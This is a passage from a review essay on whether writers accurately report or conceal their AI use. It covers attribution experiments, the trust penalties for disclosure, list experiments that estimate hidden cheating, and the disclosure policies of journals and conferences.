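The participants had only just produced the cards, so forgetting can't explain why so few named the AI. The empty box may be part of the reason. In a second experiment, in December 2022, 96 people received finished cards and picked the authors from a menu that included "AI", "GPT-3" and their own name. Of these, 71 (74%) named the AI, compared with seven of the 30 people (23%) who had accepted a finished card in the first experiment. The two experiments differed in other ways too, but only the menu showed people that an AI was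 a possible answer.

The second experiment also tested whether people give a human ghostwriter more credit than an AI. Each participant received two cards written by GPT-3, one presented as the work of an AI and the other as the work of a person called Sasha. Participants felt slightly more ownership of the "AI" card, and 79 of them credited the human ghostwriter for the other card, compared with 71 who credited the AI for its card.

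People may well be readier to credit a human than an AI, but this gap of eight people out of 96 doesn't establish it. Draxler and colleagues report a test statistic of 31.92 for the gap, where anything above 3.84 counts as significant, but with the counts they published, the statistic can't exceed 8. Its exact value depends on how many people credited only one of the two ghostwriters. It would be as low as 1.5 if many people credited Sasha alone and nearly as many credited the AI alone.

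People who felt that a card belonged to the AI were only a little more likely to name the AI, with a correlation of 0.24, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The correlation for Sasha was almost the same, at 0.26. Participants seem to have treated both cases as ghostwriting, in which the person who sends the text signs it.

These unsigned contributions are not false reports, because nobody had told the participants whom to name, and signing a postcard is different from answering the question "Did you use AI?" In the first experiment, 17 of the 30 participants thought that marking AI-assisted text should not be compulsory, and one described the AI as "just a tool to say what the writer wants to say." Scientific publishers have since reached a similar view of bylines. Draxler and colleagues note that journals such as *Nature* don't accept an AI as an author and want authors to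 mention it in the methods section instead. A byline therefore reveals little about AI use, and people who leave the AI out of it might still report its use accurately when asked.

### Direction or wording

Writers who do describe the AI's contribution could still get its nature wrong, for example by remembering that they took an idea but overlooking that they also took its wording. Welzel and Vincent's main experiment may seem to show this. Its 47 participants wrote about an O. Henry story in which one of two old friends has become a policeman and the other a wanted man. Participants evaluated one character's decision and rewrote the final scene from the other's point of view. Those who saw the AI suggestion during the evaluation got a complete answer, while those who saw it during the rewriting got a five-point outline.

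People's texts moved toward the suggestion, but not far. Welzel and Vincent measure the shifts in standard deviations, where 0.2 is conventionally small and 0.5 medium. The shift was 0.29 for shared words, 0.33 for a measure that combines words with their grammatical roles, and 0.44 for positive or negative tone. It was 0.26 for meaning, which could be chance. The shift in shared words barely reached the usual threshold for significance. Welzel and Vincent rightly call the tests exploratory, since they used four measures and did not correct for testing several at once.

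Most of the increase in overlap came from the evaluation task, where people saw a complete answer. The Jaccard overlap, which measures shared vocabulary, averaged 0.128 when people saw the suggestion and 0.104 when they didn't. If the suggestion and a participant's answer each contained 100 different words, they would share about 23 words instead of 19. With the outline, the overlap rose only from 0.082 to 0.087, which could easily be chance.

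After the task, participants described in their own words whether and how they had used the suggestion. Of the 37 who said they had used it, 22 (59.5%) said it gave them direction, and 10 (27%) mentioned wording or paraphrasing. Together with the measured rise in shared words, these figures might suggest that many writers did not notice the wording they took.

The experiment can't support that conclusion. The rise in overlap is an average over the whole group, so the ten people who mentioned wording could account for much of it. The question was also open-ended, so someone who wrote "it gave me a direction" hasn't denied taking a phrase. And 22 of the 37 had seen only the outline, which offers a structure but hardly any sentences to copy.

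The few extra shared words may not have come from copying. The complete answer quoted three lines from the story, so a writer who took only its choice of evidence would have repeated those words too. Checking the accuracy of someone's report would require comparing it with their own text, passage by passage. Welzel and Vincent did not do this, and they say they did not directly measure the gap between what people reported and how closely their writing matched the AI's.

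In a small follow-up, four students wrote in an editor that continuously displayed how similar their text was to the AI's. One of the four remarked that they had expected the structural similarity to be higher, which suggests that this student had given themselves too little credit for the structure.

### How ownership changes with reliance

In several experiments, people felt less ownership of the work when the AI did more of it, which suggests that they don't automatically give themselves credit for everything they handle.

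Participants in Draxler and colleagues' study felt most in control of the postcard they wrote themselves, less in control of the one they edited, and least in control of the two kinds they couldn't change. Those who felt more in control also tended to feel that the text was theirs. But changing up to 30 words of a card that was supposed to run to 100 or 200 words didn't detectably increase their feeling of ownership, even though it made them feel more in control.

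In *AI Personalization Paradox*, Qin, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that people felt less ownership of their essays when the AI's suggestions drew only on passages they had highlighted, even though they had put in more work beforehand. The 46 participants read two opposing articles on a subject such as vaping and then wrote an argumentative essay with AI suggestions. The AI drew only on the highlighted passages for 24 of them and on the full articles for the other 22. The first group highlighted more and read for longer, but then edited less, relied more on the AI and gave themselves less credit.

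A simple version of the availability explanation doesn't easily account for this. The people who selected the AI's material had spent more effort on reading, and that effort should have come easily to mind when they divided the credit. Qin and colleagues suggest that these people had come to see highlighting as a way to feed the AI. If so, people count only the effort they put into the writing itself toward their own share. Qin and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which writers gave the AI more credit than themselves, especially when it had been involved from the outset, so people don't always favour themselves.

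The closest comparison of felt and measured authorship comes from an experiment by Park and colleagues, who logged every message and draft and also asked people how they felt. Participants had 30 minutes to write an argumentative essay of at least 300 words. Before each new message to the chatbot, they rated from 1 to 7 how confident they were that they could complete the essay on their own. At the end, they rated on the same scale how much they felt like the author and how much control they had.

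Park and colleagues compared three groups that started out about equally confident. Confidence stayed about the same for 171 people, while 83 finished at least two points lower than they started, and 33 lost at least two points but regained most of them. Compared with the steady group, those who finished lower more often asked the chatbot to edit their text directly, and their essays shared more wording and meaning with its replies. They also felt less like the authors and less in control. The people who recovered fell between the other two groups in felt authorship, but their essays' overlap with the chatbot's replies didn't clearly differ from either group's.

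Felt and measured authorship therefore moved in the same direction, though by very different amounts. One can convert the test results into the share of the variation among writers that goes with their group:

| Measure | Share of variation that goes with the group |
|---|---|
| Wording shared with the AI | 4% |
| Similarity in meaning to the AI's text | 4% |
| Feeling of control | 9% |
| Feeling of being the author | 21% |

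The feelings may appear more sensitive partly because of how Park and colleagues measured them. Participants rated confidence, control and authorship on a seven-point scale, and a discouraged person may give low ratings to everything. The overlap scores came from the texts, so they couldn't reflect such a mood. The direction of causation is also unclear. People who lost confidence may have turned to the AI for more text, or seeing so much AI text in their essay may have made them doubt that they could have written the essay alone.

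Park and colleagues don't report the correlation between felt and measured authorship across individual writers, which a teacher or editor would want to know. Differences between the three groups could contribute only about 0.1 to that correlation (the square root of 0.04 times the square root of 0.21). Writers within each group may have judged their reliance well or badly, which could make the overall correlation much stronger or cancel it out.

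People can claim too much credit even when their estimates of the AI's share correlate perfectly with its actual share. Suppose an AI writes 20%, 50% and 80% of three essays, and the writers estimate its share at 10%, 25% and 40%. The correlation is perfect, but each writer has halved the AI's contribution. Researchers can't detect this kind of error from the ratings in these experiments, because they can't tell from a log that someone who rated their sense of authorship 5 should have answered 4.

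### Whether writers overclaim against a chatbot

None of these experiments compared writers' estimates of their own share of a text with a log that measured the same thing. They show that people often leave the AI's name off text they feel belongs to it, and tend to feel less ownership when they rely on it more. The claim that people exaggerate their own share comes from research on human teams. The closest direct evidence involving AI is the memory experiment by Zindulka and colleagues, in which people later claimed as their own 62% of the ideas that the AI had supplied and they had written up. But they also credited the AI with some of their own ideas, and they judged single items rather than dividing up a whole.

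The availability explanation is also an inference, and people might overclaim either more or less with a chatbot than with a human partner. They may overclaim less because the chatbot's contribution appears in full on the writer's screen, often with a transcript to consult afterwards, whereas much of a human partner's work happens out of sight and is easy to overlook. They may overclaim more because a chatbot shows no sign of effort and doesn't object when the writer takes too much credit. Someone who would hesitate to claim a colleague's paragraph may not hesitate to claim one that a chatbot generated in seconds.

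If the habit carries over at the strength assumed in the example of the teams, it would distort some reports more than others. A writer who did half of the work and noticed only two-thirds of the AI's contribution would claim 60% of the work. A writer who did a fifth, with the same oversight, would claim 27% and still say that the AI did most of it. Errors of this size would matter to someone who relies on the exact percentage, but they wouldn't lead a heavy user to report no use at all.

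The wording of the question should matter too. People in human teams claimed less credit after thinking about what the others had done, and a disclosure form asks about the AI's contribution from the start. If thinking about a chatbot's contribution has the same effect, authors who fill in such a form should exaggerate their own part less than students asked "How much of this essay is your own work?"

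Researchers could test this without logs by randomly splitting a group of AI users in two, then asking one half to estimate their own share of the work and the other half to estimate the AI's. Suppose the first half put their own share at 70% on average and the second half put the AI's at 45%, for a total of 115%. The sum test would work again, with the second half's answers used in place of the AI's own estimate.

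## Hiding AI use, and how surveys try to measure it

*Concealment* means knowing that AI contributed, understanding that the question covers it, and not saying so. For example, a student may know that a chatbot wrote half of an essay, and that the submission form asks about this, but leave the AI box blank. A teacher who sees only the blank box cannot tell whether the student concealed the AI use, forgot it, or misread the question as asking only about unedited AI text.

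The student who forgot could check a saved chat, and the one who misread needs a clearer question. Neither remedy would help with a student who is hiding AI use and will admit it only if the risk is low. Researchers who study concealment therefore ask about AI use in a way that makes an honest answer safer, and count the extra admissions as hidden use.

In interviews for *Stuck in a Spiral* (2026), most of the 19 computing students said they hid their AI use from classmates and instructors. Students closed tabs or dimmed their screens, which suggests they were hiding it deliberately rather than forgetting to mention it. They felt guilty about this, but the guilt didn't lead them to disclose. Eight of the 19 were comfortable telling close friends or people who used AI openly, so a student's answer may depend on who is asking. Among marketing staff, *Why Hide AI Use?* links silence about AI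 to several combinations of causes, including fear of a bad evaluation, distrust of management and unclear company policy.

### What disclosing costs

People who disclose AI use often lose others' trust. *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) describes 13 experiments that Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann of the University of Arizona ran with more than 5,000 participants. Students trusted a professor 16% less after learning that AI had been used for grading. Clients trusted graphic designers 20% less after a disclosure, and investors trusted firms 18% less when their advertisements disclosed AI use. Softer wording, such as a note that the AI had only proofread or that a person had reviewed its output, did not prevent the loss of trust.

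Trust fell even further when someone else exposed the AI use. Disclosing therefore preserves more trust than hiding only if exposure is likely. If disclosing would lower trust in a designer by 20 points and exposure would lower it by 30, hiding loses less trust on average when the chance of exposure is below two-thirds.

A later paper by Schilke and Reimann, *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (2026), reports one such experiment. Ninety-four people imagined working for a warehouse company and read a letter in which the managing director dismissed a coworker. Some then saw that the director had drafted it with ChatGPT, while the others saw only a loading wheel. Trust in the director averaged 2.38 with the disclosure and 2.81 without it, a difference of 0.46 standard deviations. If we picked one person at random from each group, the one who saw the disclosure would be less trusting about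 63% of the time.

With so few people, the true difference could be anything from almost nothing to about 0.8 points, although a repeat of the experiment showed the same pattern. Many people would also expect a manager to write a dismissal letter personally. Participants who saw the disclosure found the director's way of working less typical, and the director less committed and less authentic. If people lose trust because AI use seems unusual, the loss should shrink as AI use becomes ordinary.

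The penalty for honesty also depends on the alternative. The warehouse experiment compared disclosure with silence, which is an option when disclosure is voluntary. On a compulsory form, an author can hide AI use only by denying it. *Influence of physician and consumer demographics on AI-use penalties in primary care* comes closer to that case. Its 1,030 participants read advertisements for fictitious family doctors and rated those who said they used AI as less warm and less competent than those who said they never did. Participants were also less willing to book an appointment with the doctors who said they used AI.

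For scientific papers, the penalty for disclosing AI use may depend on how much the AI did. Leysen and colleagues took 150 papers submitted to ICLR 2027 and changed only the section on AI use, testing up to nine statements per paper. Six AI reviewers, five of them language models, produced 23,652 reviews. The table shows how much each kind of statement changed a reviewer's average rating, compared with a statement that the authors had used no AI.

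| Statement about AI use | Change in rating (scale of 0 to 10) | Reviewers with a significant drop |
|---|---|---|
| Help with writing, code or research | −0.07 to +0.13 | None |
| An AI agent planned and ran the experiments | −0.48 to +0.03 | Three of six |
| AI did all the work | −4.12 to −0.22 | All six |

A small drop in rating can matter for papers near the cutoff. Leysen and colleagues simulated a conference that accepts the top 27.4% of papers based on one AI reviewer's ratings. They then switched one accepted paper at a time to the statement about an agent. For the three reviewers that penalised this statement, the share of accepted papers that lost their place was 8 to 18 percentage points higher than when the unchanged papers were reviewed a second time. These figures are for ratings on the kind of scale a review form allows. On a much finer scale, the difference for one reviewer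 was 77 points.

An author whose agent ran the experiments can therefore avoid the penalty without denying AI use, by saying only that the AI helped with the writing, which reviewers did not penalize. Any tally would count such a paper as a disclosure, so the disclosure rate would not reflect the concealment. Reviewers may have good reason to doubt experiments that an AI ran, but Leysen and colleagues reply that they should then check the evidence in the paper, which was identical in every version. Even if the penalty is fair, it gives authors a reason to hide how much the AI did.

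The reviewers in this experiment were machines, and Leysen and colleagues found no study of whether the statement alone changes a human reviewer's rating. The closest evidence, which is mildly encouraging, comes from *LLM or Human?* (Akpinar, Avula and colleagues, 2026). In that study, readers with machine-learning expertise rated research abstracts that a language model had edited above those written by people alone or by the model alone. According to Leysen and colleagues' summary, readers who knew which version was which rated all three higher than readers who had to guess.

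*Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) found that news readers' trust fell only when the disclosure of AI use was detailed, though even a one-line notice led more of them to check the sources. About two-thirds of the participants still said they preferred the detailed version. A newspaper may therefore lose more trust by giving readers the detail they ask for than by printing a vague line.

These results conflict with Schilke and Reimann's finding that even a mention of proofreading lowers trust. This may be partly because Schilke and Reimann asked about the person, whereas Leysen and colleagues and Akpinar and colleagues asked about the text. A reader who learns that AI was used can think less of the author without thinking less of the paper, so an author who cares about both judgments has some reason to hide even light use.

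People who hide their AI use can still be penalised for it. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) analysed nearly 7,500 applications to an American master's programme that prohibited AI. In 2025, most applicants submitted at least one essay that was mainly AI-generated. The programme admitted applicants with AI-written essays less often than comparable applicants who hadn't used AI. In a separate experiment, admissions officers often recognised AI writing and gave lower ratings to essays they believed were AI-generated. But applicants who disclosed their AI use would have admitted breaking the rules, so hiding it may still have been better for them.

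### Asking students about their peers

The experiments show why people might hide AI use, but not how many do. Surveys that ask directly are subject to *social desirability bias*, the tendency to give answers that make the respondent look good. Anonymity reduces the problem without removing it, because people may also want to look good to themselves. The same bias may lead employees to exaggerate their use if their company encourages AI, as Alex Imas, an economist at the University of Chicago, points out in Chicago Booth Review's *Why Students Lie About Using AI* (2025).

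*Indirect questioning* is meant to avoid the bias by asking people about others. Students who won't admit to using AI may still say that their classmates use it. In *Underreporting of AI Use*, Ling, Kale and Imas (2026) surveyed 338 university students. About 60% said they used AI, but the figure students gave for their peers was 90%. The researchers conclude that social desirability bias is a key reason surveys underestimate AI use.

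Their inference needs four premises:

1. The students who answered are typical of the peers they described, so the true share of AI users is the same for both.
2. The two questions measure the same thing.
3. Students have no reason to distort their answers about other people.
4. Students know, at least on average, how many of their peers use AI.

If all four hold, 90% of the students used AI and a third of those users denied it.

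The University of Chicago's *Are Students Hiding Their AI Use?* argues that the two figures should match because the students resemble their peers. This is easy to accept, since the students are one another's peers. Students also plausibly have little to gain by distorting their answers about others, though someone who feels guilty may like to think that everyone uses AI.

The two questions may not measure the same thing. According to The Hechinger Report, an education news site, 90% of the students said they believed that the average student on campus used AI. Imas similarly describes the peer question as one about "a representative friend". But if 60% of students on a campus use AI, the average student does use it, and every respondent could correctly say so. The survey would then show 60% for students' own use and 100% for their peers', even if everyone answered truthfully. To get a figure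 comparable to the share of students who report using AI, the survey would have to ask what percentage of students use it.

The survey also asked about days per week, which avoids this problem. Imas reports that the median answer for other people's use was four to five days, while the most common answer for one's own use was zero to one. A median and a most common answer can differ even within the same data. If 45% of students use AI on zero or one day a week and the rest are spread evenly over the other days, the most common answer is zero to one, but the median student uses AI on at least two days.

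The weakest premise is that students know how much their peers use AI. Someone who says "90%" is guessing from laptop screens and conversations. AI use is easier to notice than its absence, so a classmate who opens ChatGPT once in a lecture looks like a user. In a second survey, Ling, Kale and Imas asked 98 undergraduates to explain the gap. Many mentioned shame or a fear of seeming unable to do the work, but one thought a small group of real users had led others to assume that most students used AI too.

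Researchers have previously treated gaps between what students report about themselves and what they believe about their peers as misperceptions, not as a measure of lying. The Hechinger Report notes that students often overestimate how much their peers drink, take drugs or have casual sex. When colleges found that students overestimated heavy drinking, many began to publicise the fact that most students drink in moderation.

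Concealment could instead lower students' guesses about their peers. If students dim their screens around classmates, as those in *Stuck in a Spiral* did, their classmates see less AI use than there is, so 90% may be too low. But the survey doesn't show whether visible or hidden users affect students' guesses more.

The 30-point gap is the sum of how much students under-reported their own use and how much they overestimated their peers' use, and neither amount is known. If the true share of users is 75%, each accounts for 15 points. If it is 60%, there was no net under-reporting and the whole gap is overestimation. Imas acknowledges that the researchers have no record of what the students did, but he thinks the true share is close to 90%, partly because he sees ChatGPT on students' laptops when he walks through his own lectures. The 98 students' explanations make shame a believable motive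 for lying, but they don't show whether students lied, since most people can explain why others might lie without knowing whether they did.

At another college, the gap was only 2.5 points. *Generative AI in Higher Education* (2025) asked students at a liberal arts college what percentage of their peers regularly used AI for schoolwork. The average guess was 64.5%, and 62.0% said they themselves used AI at least occasionally during the semester. The questions differ, since a student may use AI occasionally for something other than schoolwork. The gap may be smaller than the earlier 30 points because these students estimated a percentage.

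Close agreement between students' reports of their own AI use and their estimates of their peers' use doesn't prove that either is accurate. Groups of students who used AI more also gave higher estimates for their peers, which suggests that people base their estimates on those around them. If students and their friends hide AI use equally well, both figures could be equally low.

A better test would also ask about a harmless behaviour in the same survey, such as using a spellchecker. If 60% of students said they used one but guessed that 80% of their peers did, shame would not explain the 20-point gap. Researchers could then measure how much larger the gap was for AI. The comparison would still be imperfect, because students may misjudge the two behaviours by different amounts.

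### The list experiment

A list experiment avoids guesses about other people. Suppose a researcher randomly divides students into two groups. One group reads four harmless statements, such as "I have a part-time job", and reports how many are true, without saying which. The other group reads the same four and a fifth, "I used AI on an essay when it was not allowed." The fifth statement adds one to the count of every student for whom it is true, so if the average count is 1.30 with the short list and 1.62 with the long one, the difference of 0.32 means that 32% broke the rule.

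The subtraction works only under three assumptions. First, the random division gives both groups about the same number of true harmless statements. Second, students count the sensitive statement honestly. They may not do so if all four harmless statements are true, because an answer of five would reveal that the sensitive one is true too. Third, the sensitive statement doesn't change how students count the others, for example by making them suspicious of the whole survey.

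Nguyen and Goto (2024), in *Unmasking academic cheating behavior in the artificial intelligence era*, used this method in May 2023 with 1,386 undergraduates at Thai Nguyen University in Vietnam. The harmless statements covered topics such as top marks and plans for summer courses, and the sensitive one was about having used ChatGPT to cheat in assignments or tests. The average count was 1.821 among the 457 students with the short list and 2.058 among the 467 with the long list, so an estimated 23.7% had cheated this way. The students with the short list were then asked directly about cheating, and 9.6% said yes.

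Nguyen and Goto call this almost a threefold difference, though 23.7 divided by 9.6 is about 2.5. If both figures are accurate, only two in five of the students who had cheated admitted it when asked directly.

Researchers can partly check the assumptions using the answers. An extra statement can raise a student's count but never lower it, so for any number, the share of students who count that many statements or fewer should be no larger with the long list than with the short one. If it is larger, either the sensitive statement changed how people answered or the difference is due to chance.

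| Statements counted as true | Short list | Long list | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.1% | 7.5% | 0.6 |
| At most one | 37.4% | 29.6% | 7.9 |
| At most two | 77.2% | 67.5% | 9.8 |
| At most three | 95.2% | 91.9% | 3.3 |
| At most four | 100% | 97.9% | 2.1 |

Before rounding, all the differences have the expected sign, and they add up to the same 23.7 points. Ten students answered five, which revealed that they had cheated. If cheating were unrelated to the harmless statements, we would expect about five such students, so there is no sign that students whose true answer was five lied to protect themselves.

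Carelessness is harder to rule out. *The Social Desirability Atlas*, a review of this bias, warns that methods meant to reduce it can confuse respondents or make a topic seem more sensitive. Careless or confused students may pick a number at random, and their answers would average 2 with the short list and 2.5 with the long one. If one student in ten did this, it would add 5 percentage points to the estimate.

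The list experiment's largest weakness is its wide margin of error. Students' answers to the harmless statements vary a great deal, which obscures the small difference the researcher is looking for. The estimate of 23.7% has a standard error of 6.8 points, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 37%. The direct question, with half as many students, has a margin of less than 3 points either way. To narrow the list experiment's margin to 5 points, Nguyen and Goto would have needed about 6,600 students in the two groups instead of 924.

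The gap between the two methods is 14 percentage points, with a plausible range from almost zero to 28. When Nguyen and Goto adjusted for students' characteristics and their school, the list estimate fell to 20.4%, leaving a gap of about 11 points, which could be due to chance. Their figures for smaller groups are even less precise. The subtraction gives an impossible minus 10% for women in their first two years, so their conclusions about which students cheat more deserve little weight.

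Another third of the students received a list with a statement about intending to cheat in future. This time the two methods agreed, with estimates of 21.6% from the list and 22.5% from the direct question. More than twice as many students openly admitted that they intended to cheat as admitted that they had done so. The university fails first-time offenders in the subject and expels repeat offenders, but intending to cheat doesn't break the rules. Students may therefore have hidden past cheating more from fear of punishment than from shame. Their schools also distributed the survey through internal systems, which is unlikely to have eased that fear. The agreement on intentions is some evidence against the idea that careless answers inflated the list estimate for past cheating, since such answers would have inflated the estimate for intentions too.

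The study supports the view that some students conceal cheating with AI even in an anonymous survey, but it gives little indication of how many. Its result also doesn't apply to AI use in general, because both methods miss students who used ChatGPT but don't consider it cheating. The list experiment with online workers by Sehgal and colleagues found a gap of only 3 points, perhaps because the workers had less at stake and so less to hide.

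### What direct answers can show

Direct questions can still give a minimum estimate of AI use, as long as few people claim use that didn't happen. *Assessing the Prevalence of AI-assisted Cheating in Programming Courses* (2025), a pilot study, reports that about a third of the students who had generated code with AI admitted to plagiarism with it. The study concludes that students are not shy about admitting this in anonymous surveys. Many did admit it, but we can't tell from the answers whether the other two-thirds had also plagiarized. Of 15 students who could have given an interview, only one agreed. The others may have wanted to stay anonymous, or may have lacked the time or interest.

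The effects of question wording can also be mistaken for concealment. Ling, Kale and Imas began by observing that surveys of AI use in the same setting disagree by up to 40 percentage points. But the survey by Bodei and colleagues showed that rewording a question can change the answers even when it doesn't make answering honestly any safer. Researchers therefore need to check that two surveys asked the same question before attributing a difference between them to shame.

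Reported AI use can also rise because people become more willing to admit it. Imas expects the shame about AI to fade as schools settle on rules. Suppose 80% of students use AI every year, and the share of users who admit it rises from 75% to 95%. An annual survey would then show AI use rising from 60% to 76%, while actual use stayed at 80%.

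## What journals and conferences ask authors to disclose

Journals and conferences differ widely in what AI use they require authors to disclose. Some journals, but not all, require disclosure even when a chatbot only corrected a paper's grammar. We can judge whether a disclosure is accurate only if we know what the author had to disclose.

### Which uses of AI count

Many journals take their rules from two advisory bodies. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) recommends that journals require authors to disclose at submission whether they used AI to produce the work. According to ICMJE's *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors*, authors who did should describe how in both the cover letter and the paper. In the paper, they should report help with writing in the acknowledgments and help with data, analysis or figures in the methods section. The Committee on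 Publication Ethics (COPE, 2023) has a narrower list and expects disclosure from authors who used AI to write the manuscript, make images, or collect and analyse data. Neither body exempts language editing.

The large publishers disagree about whether authors should disclose using AI for language editing. Elsevier's *Updated generative AI policies for journals* exempts basic checks of spelling, grammar and punctuation. Under Springer Nature's earlier *AI guidance for our researchers and communities*, authors did not need to declare "AI assisted copy editing", but under its newer *AI Guidance for Researchers, Editors and Reviewers* they should.

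Even under the newer rule, authors must decide where light polishing ends and extensive copy editing begins. *Springer Nature Journal Policies* (2026), one journal's summary of the rules, puts "extensive copy editing" in a middle tier of risk, together with AI suggestions for experimental methods. Manusights' *Nature Methods AI policy* interprets the tiers to mean that authors must disclose extensive copy editing but are only encouraged to disclose light polishing.

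In computer science, the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) asks authors to disclose when they use AI to create content such as text, tables, code or data. The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), which runs EMNLP, bases its rule on how new the AI's text or ideas are, according to Mohapatra and Pruthi. For its 2026 meeting, ICLR required authors to disclose any use of a language model. For 2027, ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for research and writing papers* requires disclosure for 12 kinds of task and only recommends it for 16 others, including edits for readability.

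Balospe's *Journal-policy landscape on AI authorship* describes a rule at *Science* much like ICMJE's, but this anonymous fact sheet marks its quotations as unverified.

| Rule | What authors should disclose | Language editing | Where |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICMJE | Any AI use in producing the work | Included | Cover letter, and acknowledgments or methods |
| COPE | Use for writing, images or data | Included | Methods or a similar section |
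| Elsevier | Use in preparing the manuscript | Basic checks exempt | Separate declaration, and captions of AI-made images |
| Springer Nature | Use in the research or the manuscript | Included since the reversal | Declaration at the end, and methods for research use |
| *Science* (per Balospe) | Use in the research or the writing | No exemption mentioned | Cover letter, and acknowledgments or methods |
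| ACM | Content that AI created | Not mentioned; authors in doubt should disclose | In the paper, for example in the acknowledgments |
| ACL | Depends on how new the text or ideas are | Depends on what it adds | At EMNLP, the paper or a checklist |
| ICLR 2027 | 12 kinds of task | Recommended only | Required section, and the submission form |

The author guidelines for ICLR 2027 require an AI statement but only recommend statements about ethics and reproducibility. They are stricter than the 2026 rules about including an AI statement but more lenient about its contents, since authors no longer have to report using AI for polishing. If fewer authors mention polishing in 2027 than in 2026, the rule change may be the reason, rather than a drop in use.

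### The amount of AI use, and what silence means

Most of these rules call for the name of the tool and its purpose, but not the amount of AI use. ICMJE's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing* says users should disclose "which tool was used, and for what purpose." Elsevier's rule for books, *Generative AI Policies for Books and Commissioned Content*, mentions extent, but only the extent of the authors' oversight. An author could describe thorough checking without revealing whether the AI wrote one paragraph or the whole chapter.

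ACM asks for AI-created content to be "fully disclosed", but its sample disclosure says only that ChatGPT generated "sections of this Work, including text, tables, graphs, code, data, citations, etc." The same wording could describe a paper with one AI-written table or one written almost entirely by AI. An author who follows the sample therefore complies with the rule without telling readers how much the AI did.

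A group of researchers and publishing staff is drafting a common standard for research articles, with support from COPE and STM, an association of scientific publishers. Their July proposal, *Towards a Global Reporting Standard for AI Disclosure* (Weaver, McNeice and colleagues, 2026), rejects a numerical threshold because the group found no clear way to calculate what proportion of research outcomes AI had influenced. Under the proposal, authors should disclose AI use that substantively shapes or replaces human judgement, or otherwise substantively influences the research or its reporting. Authors decide what is substantive by asking whether a reviewer or reader in their field would reasonably need to know about it.

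Weaver and colleagues also list four possible reasons a paper has no disclosure: the authors used no AI, used it in ways they considered minor, used it substantially and decided not to say so, or never thought about the question. Readers can't tell these cases apart because most current rules apply only to authors who used AI. ICMJE wants journals to ask whether authors used AI, but a "no" may never appear in the published paper.

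As one remedy, the group is considering requiring a statement from all authors. Those with nothing to report would declare that none of their AI use reached the threshold. This would make authors consider whether they had anything to report, and anyone hiding AI use would have to lie instead of staying silent. But the statement would not distinguish authors who used no AI from those who used it below the threshold. Weaver and colleagues also worry about the extra work for authors and journals, and about stigmatising AI by singling it out.

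### Penalties for leaving AI use out

Authors who don't disclose AI use can face serious penalties under the written rules. Under ICMJE's *Use of AI by Authors*, nondisclosure may require corrective action and "may be construed as misconduct in some circumstances." Library Learning Space (2025) and Retraction Watch's *New COPE retraction guidelines address paper mills, third parties, and more* report that COPE's 2025 guidelines name undisclosed AI involvement as a reason to retract a paper. The guidelines list it as a form of misrepresentation, along with fraud and fictitious authorship. They are advice to editors, and the wording that Retraction Watch quotes sets no minimum amount of AI use, so an editor would have to decide whether failing to disclose a minor use, such as a grammar check, counts as misrepresentation.

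Under ICLR's 2026 policy, a paper could be rejected without review for breaking the rules, including the one on disclosure. The 2027 policy lists the same penalty for falsehoods, plagiarism or misrepresentation that a language model produces and the authors submit, but it lists no separate penalty for an incomplete AI statement.

### Three hard cases

The table applies the COPE statement, ICLR's 2027 policy and the proposal by Weaver and colleagues to the same conduct, to show how much the choice of rule matters.

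| What the AI did | COPE | ICLR 2027 | Proposed standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected the grammar of every sentence | Disclose | Recommended | Exempt, unless the changes add up to something substantive |
| Suggested a hypothesis that the author wrote up by hand | Not covered | Required | Disclose |
| Wrote code that the author reviewed | Disclose if the code collects or analyses data | Required if the code implements the paper's methods | Disclose if a reader would need to know |

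COPE and ICLR have opposite rules on disclosing AI help with grammar and hypotheses. An author who used AI for both could follow COPE's wording exactly by disclosing only the grammar correction, and ICLR's by disclosing only the help with the hypothesis. A researcher who compared the two statements without reading the rules might conclude that the author had hidden something in both.

Readers of the proposed standard can also disagree about whether to disclose grammar edits. Under the standard, authors don't have to disclose grammar correction and polishing, but they should consider the cumulative effect of many small uses, so a chatbot's changes to every sentence may need disclosure. Weaver and colleagues add that some fields, such as philosophy, may treat language editing as substantive, so a philosopher and a chemist could disagree about whether to disclose identical edits.

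Disclosure rules can miss an AI's most important contribution, such as a hypothesis. COPE's list covers writing, images and data, so it doesn't cover an idea that leaves no AI text in the paper. ICMJE's wording is broad enough to include such an idea, but all its examples concern writing, data, analysis or figures, so an author might not think to mention a conversation with an AI. ICLR explicitly names hypotheses, but even a clear rule can't help authors report something they have forgotten. In the experiment by Zindulka and colleagues, people were worst at remembering the source of an idea when it came from AI and they had written it up themselves.

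Whether authors must disclose AI help with code can depend on how they classify it. ICLR requires disclosure when AI helps to "implement methods" but only recommends it for help to "create or edit software code", and an agent that programs an experiment does both. Applying the stricter category is safer, but an author could honestly choose the other. The proposed standard requires authors to disclose decisions they delegate to AI, even if they review the resulting code later.

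### What researchers want to know and what authors tell them

Mohapatra and Pruthi found that 35 of 65 leading computer science conferences had an AI disclosure policy. Of these, 29 based theirs closely on a professional society's policy, most often ACM's. The four main societies had each revised their policies only one to four times since early 2023, mostly in minor ways, while AI tools went from chatbots to agents that can run experiments. None of the four specified which details a disclosure must include.

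In a survey, 109 computer scientists rated 21 tasks from 1 (disclosure not needed) to 5 (always needed). The average was 2.95, close to "sometimes needed". Of the five phases of research, design received the highest ratings and writing the lowest.

| Task | Average rating | Share of ICLR 2026 disclosures that mention it |
|---|---|---|
| Generating synthetic data | 4.02 | 2.1% |
| Translating a paper | 3.31 | 1.6% |
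| Creating or editing code | 2.96 | 16.1% |
| Editing for readability | Below 2.5 | 96.5% |

Authors therefore mostly disclose the help that readers care least about. The table can't show whether they are hiding other uses, because the percentages depend on what authors used AI for as well as on what they chose to mention. If 1,000 authors used AI, 965 of them for editing and 21 for synthetic data, and all of them disclosed every use, the shares would be 96.5% and 2.1%, as they are in the table. The shares would also be the same if 200 authors had generated synthetic data and 179 of them had left it out. Mohapatra and Pruthi suggest that authors may use AI more for editing because they consider it more acceptable.

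The smallest percentages are also uncertain because the language model that sorted the disclosures by task didn't always agree with human readers. It scored 90.6 out of 100 for agreement, on a measure that combines missed tasks and wrongly added ones. A few mistakes in every hundred disclosures could greatly change a share of 2%, but would hardly affect the finding that editing dominates.

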